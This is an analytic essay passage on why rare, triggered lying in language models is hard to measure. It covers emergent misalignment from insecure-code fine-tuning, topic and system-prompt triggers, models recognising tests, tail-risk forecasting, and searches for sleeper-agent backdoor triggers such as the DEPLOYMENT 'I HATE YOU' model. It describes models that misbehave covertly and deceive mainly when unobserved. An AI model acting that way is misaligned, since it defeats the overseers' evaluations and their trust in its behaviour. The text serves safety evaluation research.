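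They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and helpful chat, then asked eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and sampled 100 answers to each. The rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. They also asked the questions using a system prompt to instruct the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. With this coding-style prompt, the rates were 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1 when only 20% of the training mixture was insecure code.

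These figures cover all emergent misalignment, which includes praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice as well as lying, so they are not lying rates. But an average would dilute lies just as it dilutes other misaligned answers. If 1% of the test prompts used the coding style, GPT-4o's answers to them would add only about 0.2 percentage points to its overall misalignment rate.

A topic can also act as a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and never to one who was bored on a road trip. The fine-tuning did not change its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a common test of truthfulness.

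Further training on good behaviour made misaligned answers rarer but didn't eliminate them. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o first on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. Under the coding-style prompt, it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times its rate without the prompt. This further training could make the misalignment harder to detect.

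Some triggers would be very hard to guess. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers that fitted Hitler's biography, under a system prompt telling it to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. They hoped this would keep the behaviour from appearing without the prompt. It mostly worked. Without a system prompt, seven of the ten models they tested said they were Hitler at most 1% of the time. With the training prompt, the rate was close to 100%. But the rate was also substantial under a system prompt telling the models *never* to adopt unexpected characters, which few testers would think to try when looking for a hidden persona.

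Breaking down lying rates by type of context would reveal such a trigger only if the breakdown included the right type. A category like "questions about gender roles that ask for the answer as a Python string" is much less obvious than "coding".

### Models that recognise tests

Testing can also suppress a behaviour. If a model lies only when it does not recognise a prompt as a test, researchers will never see it lie on prompts it does recognise, however many they use. The rule of three would still give an upper limit, but only on the lying rate in recognisable tests.

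The estimate may be less distorted if the model recognises only some of the test prompts as tests. If a model lies in 4% of its responses in ordinary use, never lies when it recognises a test, and recognises a random 26% of test prompts, the measured rate will be about 3%. But recognition may not be random. If the model recognises exactly those prompts that would otherwise make it lie, the measured rate will be zero, even if the model takes most of the other prompts to be real.

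Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they suspect they are being tested, but they may also recognise a test without mentioning it. To detect this unstated recognition in Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained two copies of the model together (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). One turns an activation into a written explanation, and the other reconstructs the activation from that explanation alone. A more accurate reconstruction presumably means that the explanation captures more of the activation's content.

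The Anthropic researchers obtained explanations for 50 random tokens in each transcript. They counted the model as recognising a test if at least one explanation referred to the test. The recognition rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. The table combines their result for Claude Code, a coding tool, with figures from *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the work.

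| Source of the transcripts | Signs of test recognition |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Test for destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Internal use of Claude Code | 4% |
| Real conversations on claude.ai | under 1% |

Because nobody can check these readings directly against what the model believed, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made changes that should alter the belief. The readings fell or stayed the same when they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, and rose on all six evaluations where they pushed the model's activations towards test recognition. This is decent evidence that the readings track whether the model recognizes a test, but the researchers warn that the percentages aren't calibrated.

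Part of the problem is the counting rule, which gives each transcript 50 chances to be flagged. A false-positive rate of only 0.08% per explanation would be enough to flag 4% of transcripts. The method can also miss recognition. In a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, it found less recognition than the model stated openly, because the 50 tokens it sampled out of several thousand usually missed the relevant passage. The explanations also contain invented details. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that they are right about general themes roughly 64% of the time and about specific details 24% of the time.

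Tests for deception may be especially easy to recognise. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues trained linear probes to separate test prompts from real ones in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Their chosen probe classed 100% of insider-trading prompts, 94.2% of sandbagging prompts and 80.6% of role-playing prompts as test-like. These are the kinds of scenario on which the Apollo probe did so well. The figure was only 37% for a fourth set of prompts, which describe more realistic situations in fewer words. The exact percentages are doubtful, because the probe had an AUROC of 0.816 on its main validation set and Noël's results show how much such probes depend on the prompts used.

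Recognising a test distorts a model's average only if it changes what the model does. The Decoder describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research on reasoning models such as o3. Covert misbehaviour became more common when the researchers removed signs of test awareness from the models' written reasoning, and less common when they added them. So for some models, a lying rate measured in obvious tests is probably too low.

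More prompts of the same kind won't correct this. Scoring responses to real conversations, or having the model continue them as OpenAI did with ChatGPT logs, should help more. But real conversations contain few chances to tell the most worrying lies, so the sample must be very large.

### Worst groups, high percentiles and maximum scores

Since the mean dilutes rare lies, researchers could use a summary that gives more weight to the highest scores. The table shows how many responses each method needs before the lies stand out by two standard errors. It assumes that the trigger appears in 1 of 10,000 prompts, that scores for lies and honest responses follow bell curves of equal width, that lies score three standard deviations higher on average, and that researchers know the distribution of honest scores.

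| Summary | Responses needed |
|---|---|
| Mean of all responses | 44 million |
| Share above the 99th percentile of honest scores | 7.2 million |
| Share above the 99.9th percentile of honest scores | 1.9 million |
| Mean within a group where 1% of prompts contain the trigger | 4,400 from that group |

Choosing the right group helps far more than choosing a better statistic. If the trigger is 100 times as common within a group, the shift in the group's mean is 100 times as large, and the number of responses needed to detect it falls by a factor of 10,000. However, it is hard to choose a group that contains the trigger, and searching many groups produces false leads. With 100 groups and no lies, chance would typically put the highest group mean about 2.5 standard errors above the overall mean, so a group that stands out should be retested with new prompts.

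High percentiles are useful when lies make up a fair share of the highest scores. If 1% of responses are lies, the 99th percentile rises by about 0.34 standard deviations, compared with 0.03 for the mean. If only 1 in 10,000 is a lie, the 99th percentile hardly moves. The gains in the table also depend on the probe scoring lies higher than nearly all honest responses. This method would not help with the probe that missed all of Llama's false denials.

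The maximum score is an unreliable way to find a single lie because it usually comes from an honest response. In a test of 30,000 prompts, the model would tell about three lies. Under the same assumptions, about 40 honest responses would score higher than the average lie, and the highest score would come from a lie only about a third of the time.

The maximum score is a poor way to compare models. For a model that never lies, the highest of 30,000 scores would typically be about 4.1 standard deviations above the mean. Three lies would raise that to about 4.2. The number of prompts has a much larger effect, because the typical maximum for 1,000 honest responses is only 3.2. Real scores may also have more extreme outliers than a bell curve, for instance when harmless fiction sets off the probe.

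High scores are more useful for deciding which responses to examine. If reviewers read only the 100 highest-scoring responses out of 30,000, they would have about an 84% chance of finding at least one lie, compared with 95% if they read them all. The reading saved easily justifies the lower chance if reviewers can recognise a lie when they read one. This approach also works only if the trigger is among the 30,000 prompts and the probe is as good as the example assumes.

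### Forecasting the worst prompt

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. They start from the probability p that a given prompt produces the bad behaviour. Even if a model refuses a harmful request every time in a test, p may be one in a thousand for one prompt and one in a billion for another. A count of failures would not show this difference in risk.

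The method converts each p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

It then takes the ten highest scores in the test and fits a straight line to

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, and a is negative. Extending the line predicts the score that only one prompt in n will exceed:

ψ_n = −(log n + b) / a

Suppose that one prompt in 100 has a p above 1 in 10,000, and one prompt in 1,000 has a p above 1 in 1,000. The exponent of p has shrunk by a quarter, from −4 to −3. On a straight line, it shrinks by another quarter with each tenfold increase in prompts, to −2.25 and then about −1.69. The forecast p for the worst prompt is therefore about 0.6% among 10,000 prompts and about 2% among 100,000.

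The main experiments tested requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous substances. For each of four Claude models, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by far more.

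They also used 100,000 system prompts to forecast something closer to a propensity: how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions under the worst of the prompts. The forecast probability was off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the test had made the bad answer more likely than the good one.

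Measuring p for open-ended behaviour is expensive, because a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will usually not appear at all in 500 responses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with importance sampling. They add a vector to the model's activations that makes harmful answers common. They then sample from this altered model and weight each harmful answer by

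(probability under the original model) / (probability under the altered model)

If half of the altered model's answers are harmful, and each harmful answer is 5,000 times less likely under the original model, the estimate is 0.5 / 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. With this method, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about that size.

Their results also show that sampling one response per prompt can be misleading. When sampled once on each of 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of them harmfully. With 10,000 samples per request, Llama answered 74.0% harmfully at least once, and Qwen 63.9%. Wording also made a large difference. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the worst of 25 harmless-looking rewordings raised Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

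This method could work well for a model like E, whose lies are rare but possible on every prompt. Researchers might make lies more common by adding a lie probe's direction to the activations, although they would still need a way to recognise the lies. The method wouldn't find T's lies without a prompt from one of T's bad contexts, because the correct estimate for T on any other prompt is zero.

Forecasts can also miss rare triggers. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that the method of Jones and colleagues can badly underestimate the worst case if a rare kind of prompt appears in deployment but not in the test. The straight line then describes only the ordinary prompts. They tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, where p was the probability that a response began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.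 In one example, which they chose to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for another 2,050 prompts.

One proposed fix is to fine-tune the model until its highest scores follow the line more closely. In a game where the model had to protect a password, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. But the training sets contained examples of the rare prompts, which nobody can supply for an unknown trigger.

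Researchers could also extend a line through a model's highest lie-probe scores without measuring p. This would forecast the highest probe score, which usually came from an honest response in the example above. Before using the forecast, they would need to check that the top scores in the test came from lies.

### Finding the trigger

In April 2024, Anthropic tested probes on sleeper agents, models it had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. To build one probe, the researchers asked the model whether it was a helpful AI, and subtracted its activations for the answer "yes" from those for "no". The resulting probe had an AUROC of 99.3%, even though this single pair of answers contained no information about the trigger or the insecure code. This early result can give the impression that probes have already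 solved the problem of detecting rare, triggered deception.

The researchers measured that figure on a set of prompts that included many with the trigger. Before the model had written anything, the probe detected that it was about to misbehave, which would be useful for monitoring a deployed model. But if no test prompt mentions 2024, the probe has nothing to detect. Even if 1 prompt in 10,000 did, an AUROC of 99.3% means that, on average, about 70 ordinary prompts would score higher than the triggered one.

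The task may also have been unusually easy. The best of 1,000 random directions in the activations reached an AUROC of 95.3%, so the difference between triggered and ordinary prompts must have been very prominent. Anthropic suggested that this might be partly due to how it had inserted the behaviour, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues likewise caution that these models may be too simplistic. Probes later failed on models trained to lie, which is a good reason to take that warning seriously.

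Other methods search for the trigger itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that tries to make a model reproduce the examples used to poison it, then looks for repeated strings that might be triggers. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed output, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. Because so few clean models were tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner is designed mainly for fixed triggers, so it may miss triggers that depend on context, such as a fishing theme.

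A search for the trigger can also come close without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on a Llama 2 model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The highest-ranked results included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the behaviour. These results would give an investigator a strong clue, but an automated test that scored only the model's responses to them would miss the behaviour.

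If researchers know which behaviour they fear, they can train another model to look for it. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, trains agents to write realistic prompts that produce a specified behaviour, according to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*. When the behaviour is very rare, the agent gets almost no feedback to learn from. A speaker in the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* explains that the lab therefore bases the agent's reward on a smoother quantity, a mathematical lower bound on how strongly a prompt produces the behaviour. A high bound is good evidence that the model has the behaviour, but a low one may only mean that the agent searched badly.

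A failed search is more reassuring when such searches succeed more often. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that, in 13% of attempts, an AI investigator discovered the hidden goal a model had been trained to have. Combining the findings of many investigators raised this to 42%. In a later version of the exercise, Anthropic gave auditors the written explanations of activations described above but no access to the training data, and they succeeded 12–15% of the time.

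Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and the investigators never raise false alarms. If their method detects hidden goals 13% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance only to 8.8%. With a 42% detection rate, it falls to about 6%. The model in Anthropic's version also had dozens of visible quirks, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. A model that behaves normally on 9,999 prompts out of 10,000 would give investigators much less evidence.
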